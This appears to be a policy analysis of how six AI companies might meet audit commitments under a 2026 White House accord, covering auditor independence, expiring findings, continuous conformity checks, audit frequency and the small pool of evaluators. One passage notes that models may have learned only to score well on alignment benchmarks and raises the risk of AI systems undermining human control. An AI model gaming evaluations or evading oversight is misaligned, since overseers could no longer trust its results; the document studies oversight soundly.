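In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made four undated commitments in an accord with the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they agreed on dates in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have formed an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

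The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later. None of the five published deadlines covers how long a company may keep the same auditor or who pays the auditor. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own, the arrangement that led to many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

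The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor hired on the last day of December would have to wait up to a month for the standards it was supposed to check, and the company would write those standards itself. An early start could still be useful if the auditor commented on the standards before the company adopted them. But an auditor that helped write them would later be judging partly its own work.

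Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, said that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Financial auditors can compare accounts with a detailed standard, but the first AI auditors to assess loss-of-control risk will have to develop much of their standard while they apply it.

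The lack of any rule on handing over files matters more, at least at first, than the lack of a rotation rule. If each company's first auditor invents its own methods and keeps them private, its successor will have to start almost from nothing. The six companies could avoid this with little effort by requiring in the first contracts that the auditor give any successor its tests, its settings and the reasons for each conclusion.

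### Expiring findings

The accord leaves the timing of audits open, but one of the eight design principles in Brundage and colleagues' proposal is that the timing of checks should match how fast each element changes, and that findings should expire when their conditions no longer hold. METR's verdict on the August report shows how this would work.

The auditor writes down the conclusion (the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models is low) and the conditions it depends on, such as the company not using a more capable model internally. Someone then monitors those conditions. When Anthropic's researchers start to use a stronger model, the finding expires without anyone having to prove it false, and the auditor reviews the new model. A separate finding about who at the company can stop a release would remain valid until the company changed its procedure.

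To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would also require auditors and companies to disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between the two would have to observe a cooling-off period. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

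Those rules deal with capture better than most proposals do, but they would also create work for some of the people who suggested them. Contributors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate models. According to the authorship note, contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim. This conflict of interest is open and probably unavoidable, since few other people know how such evaluations work.

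### Automated conformity checks

In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 008, a technical specification for what it calls continuous auditing-based conformity assessment. Under this approach, software repeats the certification check while the system is in use, instead of one check supporting a certificate for a fixed time.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that must miss no more than 2% of fractures. Someone first has to make that requirement measurable by deciding which X-rays count, who determines whether there was a fracture, and how many cases are enough. Monitoring software then collects the results and compares the miss rate with the limit. If a new version of the system misses 3%, the check fails and an assessor can investigate long before the next annual review.

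This record would have solved several problems in the repeated tests of AI models if it had included the model version that produced each result. But a continuous audit records only what someone chose to measure. A log showing a rise from 1% to 3% doesn't include the reason the limit was 2%, and a successor who doesn't know that reason may relax the limit. The risks Cotra has in mind don't yet have an agreed measurement to automate.

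The company would push harder to influence the choice of measurements and limits than any later result. An operator that wanted a clean record could argue at the start for leaving out difficult cases, and the software would then accurately report success for years. An outside reviewer should therefore check those choices regularly, even when every test passes.

### Freshness against workload

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines audits by a company's own auditors, who report to its board. It distinguishes audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around the model (such as access controls and incident response) and of governance (such as who can halt a release). Audits of behaviour cost the most, delay releases the most and produce findings that go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost the least, and their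 findings last longest.

More frequent audits keep findings current but take time from the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. One timetable cannot suit every kind of finding, as a simple example shows. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. Suppose a developer releases models at that pace and changes its governance every two years (an invented figure), and that audits take no time and fall on dates unrelated to either. A finding about a model then has a 50% chance of predating the newest model when it is 55 days old, and certainly predates it after 110 days. Averaging this probability over each audit cycle gives the share of days on which the latest finding is out of date.

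| Audit cycle | Findings about the model | Findings about governance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 85% | 25% |
| Quarterly | 41% | 6% |
| Monthly | 14% | 2% |

Quarterly audits take four times the work of yearly ones. They would prevent the governance findings from being out of date, as they were on a quarter of all days under yearly audits, but the findings about the model would still be out of date on two days in five. Auditing after every release would take less work than a quarterly cycle, at 3.3 audits a year, and would keep findings more current as long as the audits were quick. If each took eleven weeks, like METR's assessment of acceleration, readers would be waiting for up-to-date results 70% of the time. Shortening audits can therefore help as much as doing them more often, which favours keeping test software and trained staff ready between releases.

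Gomez and colleagues also compare three ways to staff the work: employees, an outside firm, or a mix of the two led by an internal head of audit. Employees could remember the most, because they can follow a promise from one quarter to the next and look at internal records at any time, but their salaries and careers depend on the company. Reporting to the board gives them some protection from managers, but none if the board would prefer not to know. An outside firm is more independent, but hiring one creates more opportunities for secrets to leak. In the mixed arrangement, the head of audit would provide most of the continuity but would also be the person the company had most reason to influence.

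The three proposals would leave memory in different places.

| Proposal | What it remembers | Who holds the records | Who could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Conclusions and the conditions they depend on | The auditor and the company, with full reports for the board and sometimes a regulator | Auditors who want more work or access |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | A series of measurements | Whoever runs the checks, often the company | Whoever sets the measurements and limits |
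| Gomez and colleagues | Findings and promises across the whole company | The company | Internal auditors, especially their head |

None of them includes a rotation rule like those many countries impose on financial auditors. They can also be combined. Automated checks could alert an outside auditor when a condition has failed, and the internal auditors could keep the list of unresolved promises. The outside auditor should hold a copy of that list, because otherwise the company would control the only record of its promises.

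### A small supply of evaluators

All these arrangements need qualified people. METR's assessment of acceleration took about 28 weeks of one person's time. If the six companies in the accord each released a major model every 110 days, repeating that assessment for every release would take about 550 person-weeks a year, or roughly a dozen full-time specialists. That would cover only one question at each company. METR lists 27 people as technical staff, and it also evaluates new models, investigates incidents and studies monitoring systems.

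Funding for AI evaluators is growing faster than the number of experienced people can. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although companies do give it large amounts of free use of their models. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated. Fees could support more evaluators than donations can, but they would also give evaluators an incentive to please their clients.

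Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Having more organisations makes rotation easier in principle, but they specialise in different things, and an expert on biological weapons cannot simply take over an assessment of research acceleration.

Developers recruit from the same small group. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. When Korbak and Balesni led the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in July 2025, Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the American institute.

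Such moves take knowledge away from the evaluators, but some of it remains useful. A former evaluator inside a developer may understand what outsiders need and argue for giving it to them, as Korbak's account of his job suggests. The danger is that in the months before the move, an evaluator may be judging a prospective employer. A cooling-off period reduces that danger but keeps a scarce specialist out of work she is qualified to do. Disclosure and a second reader, which METR used, are much less restrictive, but they work only if the evaluator admits to talking with the prospective employer.

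Secrecy makes it even harder to rotate evaluators among companies, which is the obvious way for so few people to give six companies a fresh look. Anthropic said the evidence it redacted could help its competitors, and an evaluator who had seen it would still know it when she moved to the next developer. Financial auditors also know their clients' secrets, but a client's accounts would seldom help a rival build a better product. Developers might accept evaluators who moved after a year or two, when the information had lost most of its value, or allow frequent moves only for people who test finished models and never see how the company trains them.
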